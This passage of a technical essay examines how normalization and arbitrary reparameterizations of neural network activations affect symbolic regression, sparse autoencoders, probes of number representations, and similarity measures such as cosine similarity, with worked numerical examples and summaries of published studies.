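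Functions such as the sine are even more sensitive to normalization. For example, z-scoring the pendulum's angle would usually remove the true law from SINDy's candidates, because the angle would no longer be in radians.

### Power laws and an unknown zero

Logarithms turn power laws into straight lines. If y = 3x², then log y = log 3 + 2 log x, and the slope of 2 is the exponent. Multiplying x by ten moves the line but doesn't change its slope. The exponent is therefore well defined for the positive activations of ReLU units, which can be rescaled but not shifted.

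A shift does change the slope. Suppose y is the square of some activation, but a reparameterized copy of the network stores that activation with 5 subtracted. In the copy, y = (x + 5)², and the slope of log y against log x is

$$\frac{d\log y}{d\log x} = \frac{2x}{x+5}.$$

This rises from 0.33 at x = 1 to 1.33 at x = 10 and 1.90 at x = 100. A straight line fitted to the logarithms at x = 1, 2, 5 and 10 has a slope of 0.79 and an R² of 0.97. A researcher could easily report that y grows as x to the power 0.79, even though a different zero would have given an exact square. Such shifts are possible between two linear maps, for example.

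Many ReLU activations are exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. Analysts often use log(1 + x) instead, but the result then depends on the activations' scale. log(1 + x) grows 9.6-fold as x rises from 0.01 to 0.1, almost in proportion to x, but only 1.5-fold as x rises from 100 to 1,000. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10,000 and adjusting the next layer to match would move values from the first range to the second, changing the transformation from nearly linear to nearly logarithmic.

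### Axes chosen by the data

Rotating the residual stream rotates its principal components too, so the coordinates along them stay the same except for their signs. PCA therefore suits the stream of an RMSNorm model. It suits ReLU units less well, because rescaling one of them changes the directions in which the data vary most.

Whitening removes these stretches as well. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, use the standard recipe. They subtract the mean μ and compute the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances and covariances of the coordinates. They then split it into EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal axes and the diagonal matrix D holds the variances along them. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the whitened activations are

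$$z = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

If an engineer first multiplies the activations by any invertible matrix, the whitened data change only by a rotation. But whitening leaves that rotation completely open. For example, the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a variance of 1 along each axis and no correlation, and both facts remain true after any rotation. A rotation by 45 degrees gives new coordinates v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, in which

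$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac12\left(v_1^2 - v_2^2\right).$$

The left side has three nodes and the right side has nine. Both sets of axes are equally white, so the variances give no reason to choose the set with the shorter formula.

### Equations that normalization creates

Some formulas fit perfectly only because of how the numbers were normalized. LayerNorm without its gains and biases makes the coordinates sum to zero and, if we ignore the tiny constant in the denominator, makes their squares sum to d, the number of coordinates. RMSNorm without its gains fixes only the sum of squares. In the earlier example, LayerNorm gave (−1, −1, 1, 1) and RMSNorm gave (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4), and the squares sum to 4 in both cases.

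With three coordinates, the two LayerNorm equations combine into a short formula. The first gives u₃ = −u₁ − u₂, and substituting this into u₁² + u₂² + u₃² = 3 gives

$$u_1^2 + u_1u_2 + u_2^2 = \tfrac32.$$

For the input (1, 2, 6), LayerNorm gives about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), and the left side is 0.86 + 0.43 + 0.21 = 1.5. A symbolic regression program would find this equation quickly and with no error. The equation holds for every input whose coordinates aren't all equal, in a trained or an untrained network, so it is no evidence about the task, even though it looks like a conservation law. If LayerNorm has gains and biases, the same equations hold after we subtract each coordinate's bias and divide by its gain.

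In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the exact equations have thousands of terms, too many for a search to find. But outlier coordinates can produce short approximate versions. For example, if two coordinates of a 1,000-coordinate stream account for 93 to 97 percent of the squared length for every token, then u₁² + u₂² always lies between 930 and 970 after RMSNorm.

In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson described a related problem that he called spurious correlation. If three unrelated measurements vary equally relative to their means, dividing the first two by the third gives two ratios with a correlation of about 0.5, because both ratios rise when the third measurement falls. Dividing activations by the length of their vector can have the same effect. For example, two tokens might both have the value 10 in coordinates 1 and 2, but have vectors of lengths 100 and 50. After division, both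 coordinates are 0.1 for the first token and 0.2 for the second, so the coordinates appear to rise together.

LayerNorm makes the coordinates sum to zero, which has the opposite effect. If d coordinates have equal variances and always sum to zero, their pairwise correlations must average −1/(d − 1). This average is −0.33 for four coordinates but only about −0.0002 for 4,096, so the effect matters mainly in small networks.

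These correlations are real in the next block's input, which is normalized, but they are misleading as evidence that earlier layers computed two coordinates from the same information. As a check, a researcher can pass random vectors through the same normalization and repeat the search. If a formula fits the random vectors equally well, it comes from the normalization.

### How scale affects the search itself

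Even when two normalizations allow the same formulas, a search program may find different ones. One reason is that a formula gets shorter if the normalization happens to make its constants equal to 1 or 0, as with the thermometers.

The constants a program starts with matter too. *Constant optimization and feature standardization in multiobjective genetic programming* (Rockett, 2021) used a program whose initial constants were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the program doesn't tune its constants, it has to build larger ones, such as 32, by arithmetic. Its substitute for division, a/√(1 + b²), never gives a result larger than a, so only addition and multiplication help. Building 32 from constants alone takes at least 11 of them, or 21 nodes including the operations. Z-scoring the data reduces the need for such large constants.

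PySR avoids this problem by fitting constants numerically, but the fitting also depends on scale. Suppose we fit y = ax + b to data at x = 1,000 and x = 1,001. A small error in y can cause a large change in a and b, because increasing a has almost the same effect as increasing b. The condition number, which measures this sensitivity, is about 2 million. After z-scoring, the two x-values are −1 and 1, and the condition number is 1, the lowest possible.

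*Local Optimization Often is Ill-conditioned in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) reports that badly conditioned fits were common on all six of its benchmark datasets. In some fits, the data couldn't determine all the constants. For example, a formula containing abx depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b changes nothing. The same freedom lets an engineer rescale a ReLU unit, and z-scoring x doesn't remove it. Limiting the size of formulas made the problem less severe.

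Scale also determines which errors count most. With squared error, a 10 percent error counts as 1 on a value of 10 and as 100 on a value of 100, but the two count equally if the target is log y. Squared error also gives long activation vectors more weight than short ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes training on activations after LayerNorm because the network uses them in that form, and notes that this also makes every vector count equally. Scale affects which terms SINDy's threshold deletes too, as in the Lorenz example.

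### Standardization experiments

Symbolic regression programs rarely z-scored their inputs until Owen, Dick and Whigham tested the effect. According to Rockett, they concluded that z-scoring could greatly improve predictions and usually gave smaller formulas. They suspected that putting all the variables on the same scale made suitable constants easier to find.

Rockett repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, with targets such as the strength of concrete and the noise of aircraft wings. For each of ten random divisions of a dataset, the program ran 30 times. Rockett z-scored the target every time, so we can average the errors across datasets:

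| Version | Average test error | Average number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, constants not tuned | 0.48 | 122 |
| Z-scored inputs, constants not tuned | 0.33 | 121 |
| Original inputs, constants tuned | 0.27 | 91 |
| Z-scored inputs, constants tuned | 0.24 | 120 |

Without tuning, z-scoring the inputs reduced the error on nine of the ten datasets. Formulas became longer on seven and shorter on three, so the results don't support the earlier finding that they usually shrink. With tuning, z-scoring reduced the error but lengthened the formulas on all ten datasets. An earlier study by Dick and colleagues found the same increase in length after adding a single round of tuning.

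The tuned results are the relevant ones for PySR. For someone looking for a short formula, making it about a third longer is a lot to accept for reducing the error from 0.27 to 0.24. Rockett's explanation is that z-scoring helps the search find more complex formulas that predict better. Centring may also contribute, since it lengthens products, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Formulas with 90 or more nodes are too long to read as laws, so these results are better evidence about prediction than about finding a simple relationship.

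*Standardisation and Data Augmentation in Genetic Programming* reports that z-scoring also sometimes causes erratic prediction errors, especially when the training data have gaps near the ends of a variable's range. Adding artificial data points at those ends reduced the problem, mainly for small samples.

### Are numbers stored linearly or logarithmically?

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and much of the disagreement comes from how they process the activations. A small example shows how both answers can be right. Suppose a network represents a number n by two coordinates, log₁₀ n and n/1000. The numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become

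$$(0,\ 0.001),\quad (1,\ 0.01),\quad (2,\ 0.1),\quad (3,\ 1).$$

Along the first axis, the four numbers are equally spaced, as on a logarithmic scale. Along the second, each gap is ten times the previous one, as on a linear scale. The first principal component lies about 18 degrees from the first axis, and the gaps along it are 0.95, 0.98 and 1.23, so the spacing is nearly logarithmic. But a linear fit to n can recover n exactly from the second coordinate alone. If the first coordinate were ten times smaller, the gaps along the principal component would be 0.03, 0.11 and 0.90, which is much closer to linear spacing.

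In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared two such projections in real models. One was the first principal component, and the other was partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction along which activations vary most closely with a target, here the number itself. They gave each model a prompt with three examples of a number copied across an equals sign, followed by a new number and another equals sign. They recorded the activations at the last equals sign, using numbers close to different powers of ten.

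They measured the spacing with an index β, the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. A logarithmic scale gives 1 and a linear scale gives 10:

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

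The index is higher with PLS in every model. Mistral looks almost perfectly logarithmic with PCA and roughly linear with PLS, although the PLS value is uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the best-fitting layer separately for each method, so the comparison isn't exact. The PCA result for Llama-3.1-8B is also hard to interpret because the projection hardly kept the numbers in order.

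AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS uses the target to choose its direction, which distorts the spacing. This is a good objection to PLS, but PCA also depends on choices, including how the numbers are sampled. They sampled the same number of examples near each power of ten. In a uniform sample from 1 to 1,000,000, about 90 percent of the numbers would be 100,000 or more, and differences among those would largely determine the first component.

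*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses linear probes (weighted sums of activations fitted to a target) to predict log₂ x instead of x, for numerical stability. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to the relation between the activations and the logarithm, not x itself. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, also predicted log₂ x. Their probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 on synthetic questions comparing two numbers, but only 0.51 on scientific papers. A good fit to log₂ x shows that a weighted sum of activations can recover the logarithm, but not that the logarithm describes the activations better than x does.

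The direction a probe finds also depends on its training data. Yuchi and colleagues trained one probe on ordinary decimals and another on scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². Each worked much worse on the other notation, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34, but a single probe trained on both notations worked well on both.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) avoids choosing a direction by measuring distances between whole activation vectors, using all 325 pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the best fit, differences between logarithms predicted the distances with an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for ordinary differences. Logarithms also fitted better in Mistral and Qwen models. When Cacioli fitted differences between powers of the numbers, the best exponent was about 0.01, at which a power function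 is practically a logarithm. The formulas ranked the same with ordinary distance and with cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

This is the strongest evidence for logarithmic spacing, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change any of the distances. Cacioli argues that linear probes can still succeed because the compression is smooth, so a short stretch is nearly straight. A probe with 4,096 coordinates can also fit almost any target perfectly when there are only 26 numbers, and Cacioli's own probe had an R² of 1.0 in every layer. But Cacioli cautions that other smooth forms of compression would give similar distances, so the result doesn't mean the model stores log n as a single number.

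PCA results from other models are less uniform. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) examined the language models inside systems that also process images, using the numbers 1 to 100. In the stronger group, a logarithm fitted the first principal component with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line, but in three of these models the component accounted for only 27 to 35 percent of the variance. In CLIP, an older system for matching images and text, both fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.37 for the straight line and 0.17 for the logarithm.

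Removing the overall trend reveals wave-like patterns. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows them in the vectors that Llama 3 70B and OLMo2 13B assign to numbers, after realigning and detrending the vectors with PCA. Detrending removes any slow rise with n, whether logarithmic or linear, so the waves could exist alongside either kind of rise.

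### Scaling activations for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders also have to choose a scale. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 of them on Google's Gemma 2 models. Their loss was

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0,$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, the second term counts the active features f, and λ is the price of each feature. If the activations are ten times as large, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the loss, but the price of a feature stays the same. The autoencoder would then tend to use more features.

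The lengths of the activation vectors in Gemma 2 vary by several orders of magnitude between layers. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided the vectors at each location in the model by a fixed number that made their average squared length 1, so that the same λ would suit different layers. *Llama Scope* (2024) similarly multiplies the vectors by √D divided by their average length, where D is the number of coordinates. A single factor preserves the differences in length between tokens, so the squared coordinates don't have the same sum for every vector.

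Whitening goes further and changes which features the autoencoder learns. Sarawatula and Klindt trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening, then tested how well a single feature could answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Whitening raised average accuracy from 75.7 to 81.2 percent for ReLU autoencoders and from 75.4 to 80.9 percent for a type that keeps only the k largest features. It also made reconstruction worse. The explained variance of the ReLU autoencoders fell from 0.813 to 0.772.

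Two other tests measured how well removing features erases one concept without affecting others. Whitening improved both scores substantially for ReLU autoencoders but made no significant difference for the other type, so the benefit depends on the autoencoder as well as the data. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction may get worse because whitening treats noisy directions as equally important. A researcher who judged the autoencoders only by explained variance would have chosen the unwhitened ones, even though their individual features were less useful.

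### Reporting the formula in the recorded activations

Researchers can reduce their dependence on one normalization by fitting the formula under several and converting each result back to the recorded activations. Suppose a search on the z-scored product gives 2.02z₁z₂ + 9.9z₁ + 3.05z₂ + 15.1. Substituting z₁ = (x₁ − 3)/2 and z₂ = x₂ − 5 gives

$$1.01\,x_1x_2 - 0.10\,x_1 + 0.02\,x_2 + 0.15.$$

Three of the four terms have almost disappeared, so they came mainly from centring. If a search on the original or max-scaled data also gives roughly x₁x₂, the evidence for a product is stronger. If the searches give different formulas that fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them, with their errors on new activations measured in the same units.

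The normalizations should include one that matches the transformations allowed at that place in the network. For ReLU units, this means dividing by a scale without subtracting the mean, because their zero is fixed. For the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, it means dividing all coordinates by a single factor and perhaps applying PCA. GELU activations have a fixed scale and zero, so their unnormalized values are worth including.

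Autoencoder researchers already adjust trained weights so that users can apply the autoencoders to raw activations. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the weights, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes folding both the mean and the standard deviation into them. Researchers who fit a formula could similarly publish these constants or substitute them into the formula.

Some normalizations are harder to reverse. If each vector is divided by its length, recovering the activations requires every original length. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, centres and rescales each layer, then divides all the layers' vectors for one reasoning step by a single number. This keeps the differences between layers within a step, but recovering the original sizes requires the number for each step. The method then keeps only 128 principal components, which permanently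 discards what the others contained. One can still repeat the analysis without the compression. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used 64 principal components for most comparisons, but repeated the analysis in the original space for some of its results and found similar main trends for one of its probes.

The constants also matter when testing a formula on a second model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits a formula to four z-scored measurements of each layer's geometry in one model, then z-scores the second model's measurements with the first model's means and standard deviations. If each model had its own constants, the same formula in z would become two different formulas in the original measurements.

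## What in a network has a fixed scale, and can it replace units?

Some numbers in a network, such as token counts, probabilities and differences between logits, need no normalization because no reparameterization can change them. If a formula relates an activation to one of these numbers, its constants can mean the same thing in every reparameterized copy of the network. Activations that represent whole numbers, and quantities such as angles, can also determine part of a formula. But all of these are pure numbers, and any pure number can be added to any other, so they rule out far fewer formulas than units such as metres and seconds do.

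### Quantities with a fixed scale

| Quantity | Unit | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens, or position in the text | Token | Counting |
| Attention weight | None | The weights for each query add up to 1 |
| Output probability | None | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Difference between two logits | Nat | The softmax raises e to the power of each logit |
| Loss | Nat per token | The loss is the logarithm of a probability |

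In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, each probability was e, or about 2.718, times the next, because each logit was 1 higher than the next. For any two tokens A and B,

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \ell_A - \ell_B .$$

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so two logits that differ by 1 are 1 nat apart. If the softmax used powers of 2 instead of e, a network could give the same probabilities with logits 1.44 times as large, and the differences would be in bits. The choice between nats and bits is a convention, but anyone can tell from the architecture which one a network uses.

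The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token given a probability of 0.245 contributes 1.41 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the perplexity of 10.79 that Tan and colleagues measured for Qwen corresponds to a loss of 2.38 nats per token. The token is a less dependable unit than the nat because it depends on how the model splits text. If a passage has a total loss of 250 nats, the loss per token is 2.5 nats when the model splits the passage into 100 tokens and 2 nats when it splits it into 125.

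Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that attention uses the same softmax formula as next-token prediction. Differences between the attention scores of one query are therefore also in nats. In "head 5 gives this token a weight of 0.8", the 0.8 is fixed, but the 5 is arbitrary because the heads could be numbered in any order.

### Measuring an activation by its effect

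Take the ReLU unit with the activation h = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.2, and suppose that x₁ counts the commas in a text so far and x₂ counts the semicolons. Let the unit feed directly into the logits, with a weight of 0.5 for token A and 0.2 for token B. It then adds 0.3h to the difference between the two logits:

$$0.3\,(0.5x_1+1.5x_2+0.2) = 0.15x_1+0.45x_2+0.06 .$$

If an engineer doubles the activation and halves the outgoing weights, the formula for the activation becomes x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.4. The unit now adds 0.15 times this activation to the logit difference, so its effect is still 0.15x₁ + 0.45x₂ + 0.06. The constants in the effect formula have a definite meaning. For example, each semicolon adds 0.45 nats, which makes A about 1.57 times as likely relative to B. The constants in the activation formula depend on the arbitrary choice of scale, although the ratio of 1 to 3 between the coefficients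 of x₁ and x₂ stays the same.

For an activation further from the output, researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the activation by the gradient of a logit or of the loss. Doubling the activation halves its gradient, and flipping its sign flips the gradient's sign, so neither change affects the product. Sweeney tested this on four language models by reordering the coordinates of the residual stream and flipping signs. None of the ten coordinates with the largest products kept its index, but all ten matched the original ten after Sweeney mapped the indices back.

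When each coordinate is multiplied by its gradient, a general rotation preserves only the sum of the products. If two coordinates are 3 and 1 and their gradients are 0.2 and 0.4, the products are 0.6 and 0.4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the products to 1.2 and −0.2, which still add up to 1. Where the zero is arbitrary, as between two linear maps, only a change in the activation has a definite effect. With a weight of 0.3, a rise from 3 to 5 adds 0.6 nats, and so does a rise from 13 to 15 in a copy of the network that adds 10 to the stored activation.

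### Distances and additions that depend on the output

The output can also supply a distance between two activation vectors. Park and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) weighted by p, to measure how far apart the resulting probabilities are. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 moves the output by 0.16 nats, whatever coordinates the network uses for the activations that produce them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) builds one of its distance measures similarly, by carrying a geometry of the outputs back to the activations. It reports that this geometry is much closer to the one formed by naturally occurring activations than to straight-line distance.

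Park and colleagues also found a check that resembles the rule against adding a length to a time. Researchers often steer a model towards a concept by adding the weights β of a linear probe to an activation vector h. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch, because β is a recipe for reading h and not a vector of the same kind. Let h = (3, 1) and β = (1, 2), so the probe reads β · h = 5. Adding them gives (4, 3). Now multiply the activations by the matrix

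$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation vector becomes (7, 4). The probe has to change the opposite way, to (−1, 3), so that it still reads −7 + 12 = 5. Adding these two gives (6, 7), but the sum in the original network, (4, 3), corresponds to (11, 7) in the copy. Adding the probe to the activation is therefore a different intervention in each network. It is like adding a length to a number of posts per metre. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies the length's number by 100 and divides the number of posts per unit by 100.

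Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation vector into the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's output probabilities. It adds the probe to that average and converts the result back. They prove that this reaches a chosen probe reading with the smallest possible change in the output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards the third person, ordinary addition shifted a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

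The check depends on which changes are allowed. Under a rotation, h and β turn together, so adding them gives the same intervention in every copy. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, only rotations and an overall scale are free, so the mismatch is no reason to reject the addition there.

Logit differences can also be compared across separately trained models. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), if two models give the same output probabilities, an invertible matrix relates their final vectors and its inverse transpose relates their token vectors. The logit differences are then the same in both models, but the angles between vectors can differ. This result requires sufficiently varied data. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only the last vector before the softmax because earlier layers are harder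 to analyse.

### Whole numbers inside a network

An activation can have a natural unit if it stands for a whole number. Suppose a network stores integers in an activation, and the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 turn up. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so

$$\{1.7,\ 3.2,\ 6.2,\ 7.7\} = 1.5\times\{1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 5\} + 0.2 .$$

A copy of the network that stores ten times the activation plus 3 has the values 20, 35, 65 and 80. These equal 15 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 5, so the integers are the same as in the original network.

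Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, use this idea in MIPS, a program that turns small trained networks into Python code. The networks are recurrent, and their memory is a hidden state, a vector that they update after reading each item of a list. If the update is linear, the state h after input x is Wh₋₁ + Vx + b, where h₋₁ is the previous state, and the output depends on Uh + c. Any invertible matrix A can change the state to Ah without affecting the output, if the weights change to

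$$W'=AWA^{-1},\qquad V'=AV,\qquad b'=Ab,\qquad U'=UA^{-1}.$$

Training starts from random weights, so it leaves the state in more or less random axes. After finding the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, MIPS applies five normalizers in a fixed order:

1. **Whitening** of the hidden states only serves to make the next step numerically stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** looks for axes in which W acts on each coordinate separately. Some matrices have no such axes, so this form also allows a 1 just above the diagonal, which passes the value of one coordinate on to another.
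3. **The Toeplitz step** uses changes of axes that leave W as it is to simplify the input weights V.
4. **De-biasing** removes any part of the bias b that W would wipe out at the next step, and adjusts c to compensate.
5. **Quantization** rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer.

The normalizers can change the program a lot. Without them, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list starts with constants such as 198 and 483 and updates one variable to b − c − d − e + x + 480. With the normalizers, the program holds the last five numbers in five variables and adds them.

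A tiny error can completely change the result of the Jordan step. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) is already in Jordan form. If training turns the bottom-left 0 into 0.0001, the matrix has two separate axes, along (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), which are almost parallel. MIPS therefore treats entries like this as zero if they are below 0.7. Such a wide tolerance makes sense only because the tasks involve whole numbers.

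The lattice finder then recovers the integers. For one coordinate, it computes the greatest common divisor of the gaps, as in the example. For several coordinates, it does the same with the areas or volumes spanned by the points. Trained networks are noisy, so it accepts a small remainder and chooses the tolerance that gives the shortest description of the data.

This fixes the scale but leaves the zero and the sign arbitrary. For example, the same four values can be written as 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7, which has a different zero. If the network stores two integers j and k, the pair (j, j + k) fits as well as (j, k). MIPS favors the axes with the shortest vectors, but their lengths depend on the scale of the activations. The unit also depends on the sample. If a network stored only even numbers, the finder would halve them all.

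Once MIPS has the integers, it lists the output for each combination of inputs and searches for a formula. It tries linear formulas first, then every formula of up to six symbols, using a search taken from AI Feynman. A formula must match 100 examples exactly. A wrong formula that gave the correct output half the time would pass 100 independent checks with probability below one in 10³⁰. Discreteness therefore makes each data point much more informative, which partly compensates for the lack of units.

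MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers and summing the last few items in a list. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped the tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30, the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract an algorithm. They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity makes MIPS extract a few wrong integers, so no short formula fits. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, compute with continuous values, so there are no integers to find.

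### Building discreteness into the network

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) avoids most of the arbitrary axes by changing the architecture. The residual stream of its Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers, and each block appends its output to the list instead of mixing it into the existing numbers. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small MLP usually reads two numbers and produces one. At the start of training, each input to a block is a blend of several numbers, which training gradually sharpens to a single number. PySR then finds a formula for each MLP.

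The stream can no longer rotate, because a rotated coordinate would be a blend. Copying also preserves the scale of the inputs. The MLP outputs still have an arbitrary scale, as a network that compares two bits shows. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, the target is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. PySR's formula for the MLP was

$$V = 3.57\,(y-0.41)(x-0.41)-0.61,$$

and the network's output was −0.56V + 0.17x + 0.17y. None of these constants looks meaningful. But −0.56 × 3.57 is −2.00, and multiplying out the brackets gives x + y − 2xy to within rounding, which is the exact formula. Doubling V and halving the −0.56 would change the formula for V and leave this one intact.

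The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. The failures included dividing a binary number by three (67 percent accuracy) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2 percent). The Discrete Transformer's wiring is discrete but its values don't have to be, so it also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator, which MIPS can't represent. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's ordinary operators can't express. They also acknowledge that the design gives up some of a transformer's power, since gathering information from many positions may require more layers as the text gets longer. The design doesn't help with a language model already trained in the usual way.

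Fixed scales don't guarantee a unique formula either. For a simulated spring driven by an input x, the network usually learned yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When Zhang and colleagues hid yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so both are exact.

### What survives a change of axes

When the scale is arbitrary, a researcher can still look for invariants, quantities that keep their value under all the allowed transformations. Which ones exist depends on the place in the network:

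| Allowed changes | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| A positive factor for each ReLU unit | Which values are zero, and ratios between two values of one unit | Ratios between units, and angles |
| A rotation and one overall factor | Angles and ratios of lengths | Single coordinates |
| Any invertible matrix, with a shift | The degree of a polynomial, and ratios of distances along a line | Angles and nearest neighbours |
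| Any invertible matrix on a recurrent state | Eigenvalues of the linear update | Single weights |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a linear update multiplies a vector that it doesn't turn. Suppose W multiplies one coordinate of the state by 0.9 at each step and the other by 0.5. In the axes given by the matrix A above, the same update is

$$AWA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&-0.8\\0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

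and its eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a memory halves about every 6.6 tokens. Any formula in which it halves every three tokens is wrong in all axes.

This works because the old and new states share the same axes. If the same W connected two different layers, an engineer could divide its outputs by 0.9 and 0.5 and adjust the next layer to compensate. W would then multiply both coordinates by 1, so its eigenvalues would no longer be 0.9 and 0.5.

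Polynomial degree has a similar limit. The cubic terms in the recovered Lorenz equations were recognizable as errors by their degree only because the encoder was linear; a nonlinear encoder can change the degree. For example, if ż = z² and the encoder stores u = 1/z, the law becomes u̇ = −1, so the degree falls from two to zero.

### When an invariant fails

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is the best-known example of an invariant that people use where it doesn't hold. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that give a vector to every user and every item, such as a film or product. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item. Rotating all the vectors changes neither the predictions nor the cosines. But if training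 penalizes only the size of the predictions, each coordinate can also have its own scale, as long as the users' coordinates shrink when the items' grow.

Suppose a user has the vector (2, 6) and two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are 12 and 0. Multiplying the items' second coordinate by some factor and dividing the user's by the same factor leaves both predictions alone:

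| Factor | Item vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (2, 6) | 12, 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (3, 3), (3, −3) | (2, 2) | 12, 0 | 0 |
| 9 | (3, 9), (3, −9) | (2, 0.67) | 12, 0 | −0.8 |

The items can be similar, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on a scaling factor that doesn't affect any prediction. Steck and colleagues prove that in a model with as many coordinates as items, one choice of scaling factors makes every item similar only to itself. Penalizing the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does, removes the freedom to rescale, but Steck and colleagues say nobody knows whether the resulting similarities are the best ones.

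Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in how people train the vectors. If every item vector must have length 1 during training, rescaling a coordinate would usually break this rule. Normalizing the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because training has already given the coordinates arbitrary scale factors. This is right for most collections of items, but the proof is stated too generally. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have length 1 and a cosine of −0.28. Rescaling both coordinates turns them into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.28. No such rescaling exists once the items point in enough different directions. Bouhsine also argues more broadly that a measure of similarity is meaningful only if it is unaffected by any change that leaves the training objective the same, and this principle holds up well.

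In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible matrix before the last layer of small image classifiers and its inverse into that layer. The predictions stayed the same. Cosine similarities also stayed the same when the matrix was a rotation, but a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37 percent of the images in one test.

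A similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible matrix can discard nearly everything. If a layer has three coordinates and we record three inputs, some invertible matrix turns almost any three activation vectors into almost any other three. More generally, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, such a measure gives every full-rank set of activations the same score. There is also no useful middle ground between rotations and all invertible matrices. Any invertible matrix is a rotation, a rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation, so a measure unchanged by rotations and by these rescalings is unchanged by every invertible matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, arranges similarity measures in a hierarchy according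 to which transformations leave them unchanged.

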